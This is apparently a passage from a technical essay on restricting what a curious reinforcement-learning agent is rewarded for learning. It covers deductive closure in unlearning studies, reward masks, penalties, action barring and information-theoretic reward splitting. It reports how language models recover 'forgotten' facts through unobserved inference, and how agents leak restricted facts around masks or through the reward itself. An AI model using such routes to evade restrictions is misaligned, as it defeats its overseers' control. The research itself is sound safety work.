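*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives a precise test for whether a language model's remaining knowledge reveals a fact it was made to forget. The test uses the deductive closure of a set of facts, which is the smallest set that contains them and everything a given list of rules can derive from them. A model has "deeply unlearned" a fact only if the fact lies outside the closure of what the model still knows. For example, if a model forgets that Camila Flores has a child called Wyatt Ross but remembers who her husband is and that he is Wyatt's father, anyone can deduce the forgotten fact.

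Their algorithm searches backwards from the target. Adapted to a curiosity reward, which the paper does not discuss, it gives a procedure with four steps:

1. Write down every known dependency as a rule: an agent that knows these facts can work out that one.
2. Work backwards from R to find the revealing sets. These are the sets of permitted facts that yield R and would stop yielding it if they lost any member. If other facts yield a member, follow those too.
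3. Choose facts to restrict so that every revealing set loses at least one member.
4. Try making each chosen fact permitted again, and leave it permitted if R stays out of reach.

In the two-bit example, the only revealing set besides R itself is the pair of P and XOR. The agent is supposed to learn P, so XOR is the one to restrict.

Step 3 usually has many solutions. Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 different minimal choices for more than half of the facts in their dataset. Picking the best one can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. The drug trial is small enough to do on paper. In this invented version, the designers have scored how much they value the robot's curiosity about each fact.

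| Permitted fact | Value |
|---|---|
| Batch number on vial A | 1 |
| Shelf where vial A stands | 1 |
| Stock list, with the batch on each shelf | 2 |
| Manufacturer's register of batches | 4 |
| Dosing records, showing who received vial A | 3 |
| Tremor records, showing whose hands shake | 8 |
| Published side effects of the drug | 5 |

Three sets of facts reveal R. The first is the batch number and the register. The second is the shelf, the stock list and the register, because the shelf and the stock list reveal the batch number. The third is the dosing records, the tremor records and the published side effects, which together reveal R with near certainty if there are enough patients.

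Restricting the register and the dosing records breaks all three sets, with a total weight of 7. Restricting the batch number, the shelf and the dosing records also breaks them, with a total weight of only 5 despite the extra restriction. Restricting everything in the table has a total weight of 24. Even the option with the lowest total weight expands the restricted region from one fact to four.

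Then somebody notices that the pharmacy's refill orders and the ward rota, each worth 3, together show who received vial A, so restricting the dosing records is no longer enough. The designers have to restrict the refill orders as well, for a total of 8 and a region of five facts. Restricting the published side effects instead of either would lower the total to 7, but any robot fit to work in a drug trial already knows the side effects, and withdrawing a bonus can't make it forget them. The closure therefore depends on what the agent knows at the start as well as on the rules.

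For facts that only make R more likely, step 2 needs a threshold. The designers might count a set S as revealing if I(R;S) exceeds 0.1 bits. But mutual information is an average, so a set can pass this test and still occasionally disclose R. For example, an experiment that reveals R one time in a hundred and otherwise reveals nothing yields only 0.01 bits. Designers who care about the worst case should also check how far any single outcome could move the agent's beliefs.

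A database censor controls what the user sees, but a corrected curiosity reward only removes the bonus for learning restricted facts. Suppose the robot reads the dosing records because its job requires it. It earns no bonus for them, but it now has the missing member of a revealing set. It therefore learns something about R from every tremor record it reads, and still earns the full bonus for reading it. A fixed list can't prevent this, because the designers would have to work out the revealing sets again whenever the robot learns one of the restricted facts.

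### When withholding gives the answer

The way designers enforce a restriction can itself disclose R. Database researchers learned this from controlled query evaluation, the approach behind the censors described earlier. *Controlled Query Evaluation for Known Policies by Combining Lying and Refusal* (Biskup and Bonatti, 2002) describes the approach as dealing with users who may apply background knowledge to infer more than the answers state. The censor can either lie or refuse to answer.

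A censor that refuses only when the true answer would expose a secret can reveal the secret by refusing. If someone asks whether a patient has AIDS, the censor answers "no" for a healthy patient and refuses for a sick one, so anybody who knows the rule can read the refusal as a yes. Biskup and Weibert, in their work on refusal in incomplete databases, therefore assume that the user knows both the policy and the censor's algorithm. They require that the user can never rule out that the patient does not have the disease. One way to meet that requirement here is to refuse for healthy patients too, but this means many refusals where the truth was harmless. If the censor lies instead, no refusal gives the secret away, but the user ends up with false beliefs, and a robot with false beliefs about its patients would be no use to a trial.

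A curiosity reward can reveal restricted facts in the same way. Suppose a programmer builds the recogniser from the actual list in the cupboard and cancels the bonus for any note that matches it. The robot writes "vial A holds the drug", then "vial B holds the drug", and sees which note earns no bonus. It has then learned R from the reward that was meant to remove its incentive to learn R. An information-gain correction avoids this problem because software can calculate it without reading the list. The bonus may depend on which question an observation bears on, but it must never depend on the true answer.

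### Language models that fill the gap

All of this would matter less if agents were bad at inference. The best evidence of how well they infer comes from experiments on language models, including attempts to keep facts out of them. None of these experiments involves a curiosity reward, but they test whether a list of forbidden facts is complete.

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can learn a fact that no training document states. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 documents about five places with code names such as "City 50337". The documents gave only distances and directions to known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked which city a code name stood for, the models answered correctly 56 per cent of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. An overseer reading their output would therefore not have seen the inference.

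Another task in the same paper resembles Read XOR on a larger scale. The documents showed only whether the sum of several unknown bits was odd or even, and GPT-3.5 learned to assign an average probability of 80 per cent to the correct values. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. In 2024, the researchers thought the models of the time were unlikely to manage the harder inferences that matter for safety.

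Wu and colleagues instead studied the question by removing facts. They invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details, wrote 48 rules of kinship, and taught the facts to four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They then tried to remove 55 facts, one at a time, with four standard methods. Removing a fact so that it can't be deduced from the rest can mean removing more than ten others. They therefore measured how much of a minimal set of these necessary removals the model had lost, and what share of all other facts it had kept. No method reached 0.8 on both measures with any model. The unintended losses were mostly among facts closely related to the target. When the simplest method had removed enough from the two larger models, those models kept over 80 per cent of the biographical details but only about 60 per cent of the family relationships.

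Kinship rules are strict, but most real evidence only makes a conclusion more likely. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) accounted for such evidence in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* They took 200 facts that each of two models knew from YAGO3-10, a database built largely from Wikipedia, and applied five methods of forgetting in several variants. They then collected the related facts that the model retained, up to three steps from the target, and had a stronger model rate from 0 to 5 how well these supported the target. Forgetting scored at least 20 per cent lower on this test than on direct questions in most cases, and over 30 per cent lower in more than half.

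In one of their examples, a model became unsure that B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still believed that the firm was known for its connection with Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The rater inferred the missing fact from these beliefs. The inference is a good guess and happens to be right, but it doesn't strictly follow, since companies own plenty of buildings by other architects, so a closure that contained only proofs would have missed it.

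Removing all of the supporting facts does not solve the problem either. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy that resembles steps 2 and 3 of the procedure. Their program questions a model to find chains of facts that lead to a target, and rates each chain as strong as its weakest fact. It then calculates a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain. They chose 100 targets from the Harry Potter books for each of two current models. The table gives their results for gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted answers less likely. A score of 1 in the third column means every chain is broken.

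| Model | Facts removed | Chains broken | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and all support | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and minimum cut | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Targets and all support | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.874 |
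| Qwen3.5 27B | Targets and minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.886 |

Gemma's perfect score is meaningless because the model no longer answered any question on the reasoning test correctly. The minimum cut kept Gemma working and broke more chains than removing only the targets. On Qwen, the minimum cut had a small advantage over removing everything.

A cut can only break chains that somebody has found. On Gemma, the program confirmed 1,376 chains, while the reference map that the researchers built from the books had 2,794. The program had to decode the model's internal activations to find that many, and confirmed only 828 from the model's written answers alone. On Qwen, the average score for broken chains fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. The researchers suspect that the program found a smaller share of the chains for the added targets. A restricted region in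 biology would be much larger than 200 facts.

Wang and colleagues base the penalty for removing a fact on the model's confidence in it. This is convenient, but confidence is a poor guide to a fact's value because a model can be very confident in trivia. Designers of a curiosity reward would do better to set the penalties themselves, as in the drug trial.

### How much to forbid

Restricting the full closure would remove too much of the curiosity reward in most fields. With a threshold of zero, the closure includes every fact that changes the probability of R, and in a hospital that could include a patient's appetite, sleep and handwriting. A robot that earned nothing for learning these facts would hardly explore the ward. A higher threshold restores the reward for most of them, but each one can then leak a known amount about R. As the case of the 101 patients shows, the designers then have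 to limit the total leak as well.

The closure also depends on who is doing the reasoning. Mutual information counts everything a perfect reasoner could infer, which makes the region too wide. For example, the public key that a website sends to every visitor mathematically determines the site's private key. If private keys are restricted, closing the region by mutual information would restrict every public key too, even though no known computer could derive the private key from the public one in a reasonable time.

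A region based on what a real agent can infer becomes too narrow as soon as the agent improves. Wei and colleagues accept this and define forgetting relative to a particular judge. When they compared their model's ratings with those of three doctoral students, the model sometimes found routes through 50 to 100 related facts that the students had missed, and sometimes overlooked steps that the students had seen, so a closure drawn up by either alone would have had gaps. It seems sensible to draw up the closure with a reasoner at least as strong as the agent, and to redo it whenever the agent is upgraded.

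History suggests that people underestimate how much can be worked out from open sources. In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists without access to classified information to design a credible nuclear weapon from published work, and its assessors concluded that they had succeeded. Restricting what those physicists had read would have meant restricting much of an ordinary physics library.

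The cut in the drug trial excluded little useful knowledge from the reward because the revealing sets contained local facts, such as a shelf or a dosing record, that matter to nobody outside the trial. In hazardous science, every member of a revealing set may be textbook knowledge, and then every cut excludes something useful. Designers then have to choose between a reward that ignores part of the textbook and one that still gives credit for some of the steps towards R.

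## Masking exploration bonuses in restricted states

The simplest way to correct a curiosity reward is with a reward mask. Designers list the restricted states, and the algorithm sets the intrinsic reward to zero whenever the agent enters one. A mask needs no measure of information and no variable for R, so it works with any of the bonuses described earlier.

In papers on safe reinforcement learning, an "action mask" prevents the agent from taking certain actions. This is stronger than a reward mask, which changes only the agent's reward and leaves every action available.

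### The algorithm

Let m(s) be 0 if state s is restricted and 1 otherwise. Each time the agent takes an action a in state s and arrives in state s′, the program does four things:

1. Compute the intrinsic reward rⁱ as usual.
2. Look up m(s′).
3. Give the agent r = rᵉ + η m(s′) rⁱ.
4. Update whatever the bonus depends on, such as a table of visit counts.

Step 2 has to test s′, the state where the agent arrives. Count bonuses are often assigned to state-action pairs, so the robot in the drug trial earns its bonus for opening the cupboard while it is still in the corridor, a permitted state. Testing s, the state where the agent acts, will leave that bonus in place.

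Step 4 raises the question of whether to count masked visits, and it is better to count them. With exact counts and a perfect list of restricted states, the choice makes no difference, because a masked state earns zero whatever its count. But a program that recognises restricted states from camera images will make mistakes. Suppose it misses a restricted view on every twentieth visit, and the robot sees that view 1,000 times with a bonus of 1/√N. Without a mask, the robot would collect about 62 in total. With a mask, it collects about 2.9 if masked visits count and about 12.8 if they don't, because the count is then much lower at each miss.

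If the bonus generalises between similar states, counting masked visits lowers it in permitted states that resemble restricted ones. The agent in *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) compares each observation with a memory of the current episode and receives a bonus of roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of close matches. A permitted room with one earlier match gives a bonus of about 1, but this falls to 0.32 if the memory also holds nine matching views from restricted rooms. The agent also receives its previous intrinsic reward as an input, so a run of zeros shows it where the restricted region is.

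In random network distillation, Burda and colleagues train the predictor network on all the data the agent collects. Designers should keep doing this in masked states, for the same reason that favours counting masked visits. Without that training, prediction errors in those states stay large, and the agent receives them as bonuses whenever the recogniser misses a restricted state. The training reveals almost nothing about the restricted contents, since the predictor only learns to copy a random network. It does reduce the bonus for permitted views that resemble restricted ones. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), which presents a successor method, assumes in its analysis that different states have independent targets, but acknowledges that similar states may not.

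The reward normaliser needs the opposite treatment and should be computed from permitted steps alone. Burda and colleagues divide each bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of intrinsic returns, which are discounted sums of bonuses. As a simplified example, consider single bonuses instead of sums. Suppose permitted bonuses average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a typical bonus becomes 10 after division. If the agent spends half its time in masked states and their zeros enter the estimate, the standard deviation rises to about 0.5 and the typical bonus falls to about 2. Time in restricted states would then weaken the agent's curiosity about everything else.

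### A state without a bonus can still have value

If the recogniser marks s′ as restricted and the program applies the mask after all other processing of the bonus, masking guarantees only that the agent receives no intrinsic reward for arriving in s′. This guarantee holds for any bonus and any policy.

A restricted state can still have value to the agent after its exploration bonus is masked. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definition of a state's value as the expected discounted sum of all the rewards the agent will collect from that state on. The mask removes only one term from that sum.

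Suppose a new permitted room is worth a bonus of 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and there are no other rewards. The room is 3 steps away through two restricted cells, or 6 steps away around them. The short route is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 and the long one 0.9⁶ = 0.531, so the agent crosses the restricted cells. Their values are 0.81 and 0.9, both higher than the starting cell's.

The agent would take the same route if the cells were empty, so it isn't crossing them out of curiosity about their contents, but it will still see whatever is in them. A task reward on the far side would attract it in the same way.

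### Zero is not neutral

The route example assumed that ordinary cells earn nothing. In practice, most permitted cells earn a small bonus, and time in a masked cell is then time without pay. Suppose every ordinary permitted cell earns b per step, both on the way to the room and afterwards. The short route's advantage is

0.198 − 1.908b,

which is negative once b exceeds about 0.104. The agent then goes around.

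This avoidance is an unreliable side effect because many bonuses fade as the agent learns. Once b drops below 0.104, the agent goes back to crossing the restricted cells, and a designer who tested only at the start of training would miss the change. *Never Give Up* uses a bonus that does not fade to zero, so its agent continues to forgo bonus for time spent in masked states.

Caron and colleagues describe this drawback in another way. Adding a bonus to the task reward is like asking the agent to maximise task reward while collecting a required amount of exploration. Masked steps don't count towards that amount, so the agent has to explore more in other states to reach it.

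The effect of masking changes sign if the bonus can be negative. *Spatial Graph Attention and Curiosity-driven Policy for Antiviral Drug Discovery* (2021) describes an agent that searches for molecules, with a bonus based on random network distillation. The program subtracts the running mean from each prediction error, divides by the running standard deviation and clips the result, so anything more familiar than average scores below zero. The next table uses invented numbers to show what a mask would do to such a bonus if the mean error were 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.2.

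| State | Raw error | Centred bonus | Masked after centring | Masked before centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New permitted room | 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Familiar corridor | 0.1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| New restricted room | 0.8 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Neither order of masking and centring makes the agent indifferent to the restricted room. If the programmer applies the mask after centring, the agent earns more in the restricted room than in the familiar corridor, so when nothing new is nearby it does best to wait in the restricted room. If the programmer instead sets the raw error to zero before centring, the restricted room gives the lowest bonus in the building, and the agent will give up other rewards to avoid it.

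*Never Give Up* avoids negative bonuses by using the centred error as a multiplier and clipping it between 1 and 5. This removes the attraction of restricted states, but the agent still gives up whatever reward it could have earned elsewhere during masked time. No fixed bonus for masked states would be neutral, because that amount changes as the agent learns.

### Leaks around the mask

If the bonus is masked only in certain places, the agent still earns the full bonus for learning R elsewhere, such as at a patient's bedside or through a glass cupboard door. In the two-bit example, masking only the display from Read R leaves the bonus for reading P and then the XOR, which together reveal R. Masking the XOR as well removes that bonus, but then an agent that has already seen R by accident earns nothing for reading the XOR, even though it would learn only P.

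A mask can also redirect an agent to another source of the same fact. In the alarm example from Viteri and colleagues, suppose designers restrict knowledge of whether the alarm will ever ring, and mask the bonus for the reading that inspection gives at startup. With the paper's starting probabilities, the mask cancels the reward for one bit of information gain. Listening to the alarm afterwards earns an average of one more bit in inspection mode and two in play mode, where the agent doesn't yet know whether the alarm will ever ring. The masked agent therefore chooses play and earns a bonus for learning the restricted fact from the alarm. The paper does not discuss masks; this calculation extends its example.

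A mask could unintentionally keep an agent at the border of the restricted region. A doorway that gives a partial view of a restricted room is permitted and looks unlike the rest of the corridor, so its novelty bonus can stay high while the bonus one step further on is zero. *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (2026) shows that a reward can deliberately hold an agent at a boundary, in this case by rewarding movement along the line where the agent's uncertainty reaches a chosen level. With the task reward switched off, the agent kept circling that line and seldom made an unsafe move. A comparison reward that depended only on the agent's position, and peaked at the line, did not produce such even coverage of the line.

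Misclassified states are a worse problem than the recogniser's error rate suggests. If a recogniser misses 50 of 1,000 restricted states, those 50 keep their full bonus while the other 950 get none, so training steers the agent towards the states it missed. Recognisers also tend to fail on unfamiliar inputs, which get the largest novelty bonus.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) documents a similar selection effect in agents that learn to estimate the cost of unsafe states. Some estimates are too low by chance, and an agent that minimises estimated cost selects those. The paper compares the estimates of two standard methods with true costs averaged over 1,000 episodes and finds that the estimates are consistently too low. Its remedy is to remember unsafe states and add a cost to anything that resembles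 them. Designers could widen a reward mask in the same way, but this would also cancel curiosity rewards for some permitted states near the border.

Finally, the mask changes the reward but not the world model's training. In *DREAMer-VXS* (2025), the bonus is proportional to how far an observation shifts the world model's estimate of the hidden state. Multiplying that bonus by zero doesn't stop the model from training on the observation, so an agent that crosses restricted cells on its way to a new room learns to predict them a little better each time. Designers could drop masked data from training, but the agent would then have to plan its way through those cells without knowing what happens there.

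### Penalties, endings and barred doors

A designer who wants the agent to stay out of the restricted region has three stronger tools. The next table applies them to the route example, again with no other rewards.

| Rule for restricted cells | Value of short route | Value of long route | If the short route is the only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0.729 | 0.531 | Agent crosses |
| Penalty of 0.2 per cell | 0.387 | 0.531 | Agent crosses |
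| Episode ends on entry | 0 | 0.531 | Agent gains nothing by entering |
| Entry barred | Unavailable | 0.531 | Agent cannot enter |

The right penalty depends on what lies beyond the region. Here, a penalty of 0.12 per cell is enough to make the agent go around, but keeping it out when there is no other route takes about 0.43. A room worth ten times as much would need penalties ten times as large. Penalties also make the agent averse to the cells rather than indifferent to them.

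*VAM* (2026) presents a method for training language models and tests it on chess. If the model picks a move outside the permitted set, it receives a fixed penalty and the attempt ends. A finite penalty only discourages such moves, but as the penalty grows without limit, the best policy never makes them.

Ending the episode works by cutting off future reward. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026), a simulated four-legged robot with an arm loses its future reward with a probability that grows with the size of a violation. For soft limits that probability is capped, so the robot still accepts small violations when the gain is worth it. For hard limits, any violation is certain to end the reward. The robot spent up to ten times less time violating soft limits than an unconstrained robot did, and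 it never violated a hard limit.

The method depends on the sign of future rewards. If they are negative, the agent benefits from losing them, so Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues rewrite every penalty as a smaller non-negative reward. A centred curiosity bonus would cause the same problem because it can be negative. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that faces −0.1 per step in familiar corridors has a discounted future reward of −0.9, which it can raise to zero by entering a restricted cell and ending the episode.

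Designers must also choose the reward for an episode's last step. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trains simulated robots with a recovery system that can take over, and sets rewards to zero during recovery, much as a reward mask does. When a robot fails and the episode ends, it gets the environment's own reward for that step, so failure can be punished in one task and slightly rewarded in another. The reward includes a penalty of 1 for one robot and is zero for another, while a third receives its usual bonus of 1 for being healthy, less some costs.

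Burda and colleagues found that their agents explored more rooms when intrinsic returns continued past "game over", because a risky attempt to reach a secret room then set the agent back only by the time needed to start again. In such a set-up, ending the episode at a restricted cell is a weak deterrent, since the agent restarts and keeps collecting bonuses. For the ending to work as it does in the table, designers have to cut off the intrinsic return too, which can make the agent overly cautious everywhere else.

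Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, choose the final reward more carefully. Their agent practises in its own world model, with a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. A practice run ends wherever a cautious fallback policy would have to take over in reality, and the agent then receives a conservative estimate of the reward the fallback would earn from that point. On a real remote-controlled race car, the agent earned roughly twice the fallback policy's reward and stayed within its safety limit throughout training. The safety guarantee holds with high probability if the fallback is safe from the start. It limits the total expected cost, so the agent may still visit some states that incur a cost.

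Barring an action removes it from the agent's choices. In a network that scores each action, the program does this by giving barred actions a large negative score, which makes their probability practically zero. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) compares barring with penalties in a strategy game. On a 4 by 4 map, it reports a score of 40 for an agent with invalid actions barred and 0 for an agent that received a penalty of 1 for each invalid action.

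More recently, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, replaced each forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. They also calculated future value over permitted actions only. In the route example, that second change would stop the new room's value from spreading back through the restricted cells. In the Atari game Seaquest, their agent typically went 9,634 steps before its first violation, against 4,156 for the best alternative, which used a trained classifier to block unsafe actions. It also scored higher than the agents with other safeguards or none:

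| Method | Seaquest | Ms Pac-Man | Bank Heist |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1,894 | 3,124 | 473 |
| Forbidden actions blocked only when acting | 2,150 | 3,427 | 613 |
| Penalty adjusted during training | 2,450 | 3,946 | 846 |
| Classifier blocks unsafe actions | 2,760 | 3,851 | 937 |
| Cai and colleagues | 3,062 | 4,686 | 1,346 |

The agent also visited nearly as wide a range of states as one without safeguards, so barring actions need not reduce exploration much. Agents usually lose points for breaking a rule in these games, which helps explain why the safeguards raised scores. But restricted knowledge may be useful to an agent, so barring access to it could lower the score.

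Barring an action stops an agent from taking it only while the bar is in place. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) explains that the network never learns to avoid a barred action because training gives it no corrective signal for that action. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), a filter corrected unsafe actions during training, and only 0.22 per cent of training steps broke a constraint. The fastest filtered agent also reached 80 per cent of its final performance seven times sooner than the fastest unfiltered one. But when the researchers removed the filter for evaluation, every version of the agent broke the constraints.

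All of these experiments restrict movements and moves in games, where a program can detect violations. Learning is harder to detect, and blocking one way to learn R does not change the agent's reward for learning it another way.

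## Paying only for permitted information

A mask depends on where the agent is. If the bonus rewards information gain, designers can instead base the correction on what the agent learns. They could subtract the bits about R from every reward or reward only the bits about P. The two methods give the same number for most observations but differ when an observation mixes P with R, as the one from Read XOR does.

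### Splitting the bonus

Let h be the agent's history of observations so far, and let O be its next observation. Suppose P and R together cover everything there is to learn. The uncorrected bonus is then I(P,R;O|h), the information O adds about the pair. This is a conditional mutual information, which *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) defines as the information one variable contains about another, given the value of a third.

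Entropy obeys a chain rule:

H(P,R|h) = H(R|h) + H(P|R,h)

The uncertainty about the pair equals the uncertainty about R plus the average uncertainty about P that would remain for someone who knew R. The same rule holds after O arrives:

H(P,R|O,h) = H(R|O,h) + H(P|R,O,h)

Subtracting the lower equation from the upper one gives

I(P,R;O|h) = I(R;O|h) + I(P;O|R,h)

Subtracting the gain about R from the total gain leaves I(P;O|R,h), the information about P given R. This is what someone who already knew R would learn about P from the observation.

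The remainder meets the definition of indifference given earlier. Over a whole run, the expected rewards add up to the expected drop in H(P|R), whatever order the observations come in. Suppose the agent's record gains an item that R and the rest of the record already determine. Someone who knew both could have predicted the item, so on average it doesn't change H(P|R) or the total reward. The identity for the sum is textbook material, and its use as a correction to curiosity is derived from it.

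### Three rewards that look alike

Three rewards seem to implement this idea:

- The subtracted reward is I(P,R;O|h) − I(R;O|h).
- The targeted reward is I(P;O|h), which leaves R out from the start.
- The memoryless reward is I(P,R;O|h) − I(R;O). It deducts what the observation would reveal about R to an agent with no history.

A programmer might choose the memoryless reward because a predictor that guesses R from one screen at a time is much simpler to build than one that reads the agent's whole record.

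The next table applies all three to the two-bit example. Coin and Wait earn nothing under any of them.

| Already read | Next action | Uncorrected | Subtracted | Targeted | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Read P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing | Read R | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | Read XOR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P | Read R | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | Read XOR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR | Read P | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
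| XOR | Read R | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R | Read R again | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The memoryless reward is wrong because it both leaks R and causes aversion to R's display. Neither P nor the XOR reveals R by itself, so an agent that reads one and then the other earns two bits even though it now knows R. The agent also loses a bit every time it sees R's display again, although it learns nothing new. *Interaction-Aware Parameter Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing in Coupled Systems* (2025) writes the total leak over a run as a sum with one term per step, each conditioned on the earlier steps. Without that conditioning, the terms no longer add up to the total leak.

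The subtracted reward gives one bit for Read XOR and nothing for any later reading. This is correct by the definition, but it means that an agent can collect the full bonus for P by reading only the XOR, which tells it neither bit. Oddly, it then has no curiosity left about P's own display. If Read XOR carries a slightly smaller penalty than Read P, the agent reads the XOR and stops. Something similar would happen in the drug trial if a file of permitted data were encrypted with R as the key. The robot would earn the full bonus for reading the encrypted copy and have no reason to open the plain one.

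With the subtracted reward, it would be a mistake to fix this by also restricting the XOR, as the closure procedure recommended. R and the XOR together determine P, so deducting the information about both would cancel the bonus for P too. The subtracted reward already handles combinations through the history, provided that the world model contains the connections.

The targeted reward gives nothing for reading the XOR at first. Once the agent has read the XOR, it earns one bit for Read P, but it earns the same for Read R, because R now reveals P. If P's display is broken or takes more effort to read, the agent will read R. So a robot with this reward will open the cupboard whenever reading the list inside is the easiest way to learn something permitted. The definition of indifference allows this, because R's display no longer teaches the agent only about R. A designer who wants R's display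 never to earn a bonus needs the subtracted reward, which is zero for anything that R determines.

The gap between the two has a formula. For any observation, the subtracted reward exceeds the targeted one by

I(P;R|O,h) − I(P;R|h)

which is the amount by which O makes P and R depend on each other. The XOR ties two independent bits together completely, so the gap is one bit. The gap can also be negative: when R equals P nine times in ten, Read P earns 0.469 bits under the subtracted reward and a full bit under the targeted one.

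R can still be useful under either reward. If R shows which of two doors leads to P, reading R raises the bonus the agent can expect afterwards.

### The agent's odds have to be right

The rewards cancel on average, under the agent's own beliefs. Suppose that P is a fair bit when R is 1 and always 0 when R is 0, and that the agent considers both values of R equally likely. H(P|R) is then half a bit. If the agent reads R and finds a 1, H(P|R) rises to one bit and the reward is −0.5. If it finds a 0, H(P|R) falls to zero and the reward is +0.5. The agent considers these outcomes equally likely, so its expected reward for reading R is zero.

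But suppose R is 1 in nine out of ten training runs, while the agent starts each run believing the odds are even. Read R then earns −0.4 on average, so the agent learns to avoid it. The programmer could instead set the reward to the expected gain, calculated before the agent looks. Read R would then earn exactly zero, but Read P would earn an average of 0.9 after Read R and only 0.5 without it, so the agent would learn to read R first. In a randomised drug trial, even odds are correct and the problem doesn't arise. Elsewhere, designers should check the agent's starting beliefs about R against how often R takes each value in training.

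### Why other bonuses do not split

The subtraction works because the uncertainty about a pair is exactly the sum of two parts. Other scores of belief lack this property. One is the Brier reward, which Viteri and colleagues also analyse and which is the sum of the squared changes in the agent's probabilities. At the start of the two-bit example, reading R earns a Brier reward of 1/4 for beliefs about the pair and 1/2 for beliefs about R alone. The difference is −1/4, so the agent would give up some reward to avoid the display. After Read P, both rewards are 1/2, so the agent is indifferent.

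Designers can still make the Brier reward work by replacing the subtraction with an average. They would score the agent's beliefs about P separately for each possible value of R, then average the scores using the probabilities of those values. Learning R doesn't change that average in expectation. With Shannon information, the subtraction is safe because it gives the same result as the average.

A count bonus can't be split into permitted and restricted parts. Subtracting restricted bits from it fails by the second visit, as shown earlier, and can fail on the first. If one screen shows P and R together, the agent receives a count bonus of 1 on the first view and learns one bit about R. Subtracting that bit leaves a reward of zero, even though the agent has also learned P.

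Squared prediction error comes closer. For an ideal forecaster, the average squared error equals the variance of the observation. Designers could subtract the part of that variance that R explains, but the remainder includes pure chance, so the agent would still earn a bonus for Coin. A network still in training also makes errors because it fits badly, and those belong to neither part.

### Designing experiments around one quantity

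Statisticians already use the targeted reward to plan experiments. Bayesian experimental design usually picks the experiment with the largest expected information gain about all of a model's unknown parameters. A goal-oriented design counts only the gain about a quantity the experimenters care about. *Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2024) computes this gain for models too complicated for exact formulas, and uses it to place sensors that help trace a substance drifting in a flow. In the two-bit example, the unknown parameters are P and R, the quantity of interest is P, and choosing an experiment means choosing an action.

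The gain about the chosen quantity can never exceed the gain about all the parameters. *Variational Goal-Oriented Optimal Experimental Design for Mixed-Distribution Quantities of Interest* (2026) states when the two are equal. In terms of P and R, this happens when I(R;O|P,h) is zero, meaning that somebody who knew P would learn nothing about R from the observation. The XOR fails this test at the start, which is why its targeted reward is zero.

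The choice of target can change the best experiment considerably. *A layered multiple importance sampling scheme for focused optimal Bayesian experimental design* (2019) gives an example with a single setting that ranges from 0 to 1. The best value is 1 for learning the parameter of interest and 1/2 for learning every parameter. In *Risk-Aware Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2026), the two criteria assign weight to different sensors.

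None of this is meant to protect the other parameters. Experimenters call them nuisance parameters and are usually glad to learn them if that helps, so a design that lets them learn P by learning R counts as a success.

*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a targeted reward to train a language model. After each turn of a conversation, the model receives a bonus for any improvement in its beliefs about the user's type. With users simulated by other language models, it learned more about their preferences and adapted to them better than a model trained without the bonus. In the fitness version, the users' hidden attributes include age, personality and injuries. If the designers restricted information about injuries and rewarded only information about personality, the model would still receive a bonus for asking about an injury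 whenever the answer helped it guess the user's personality.

Their bonus has the form γφ(b′) − φ(b), where b and b′ are the model's beliefs before and after the turn, φ is a score of those beliefs and γ is the discount factor. They cite a theorem that a bonus of this form never changes which policy is best, so it can speed up training, but a perfect optimiser would still end up doing whatever the task alone rewards. Designers could give the subtracted reward the same form by setting φ to −H(P|R), and any lasting incentive to learn R would then come from the task.

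With a targeted reward, designers list what they want instead of what they fear, so the list reveals less. But they have to name in advance everything the agent is allowed to be curious about. That may be acceptable for a robot in a hospital, but it defeats much of the purpose of an agent that is supposed to discover things nobody has thought of.

### Penalties on what the actions give away

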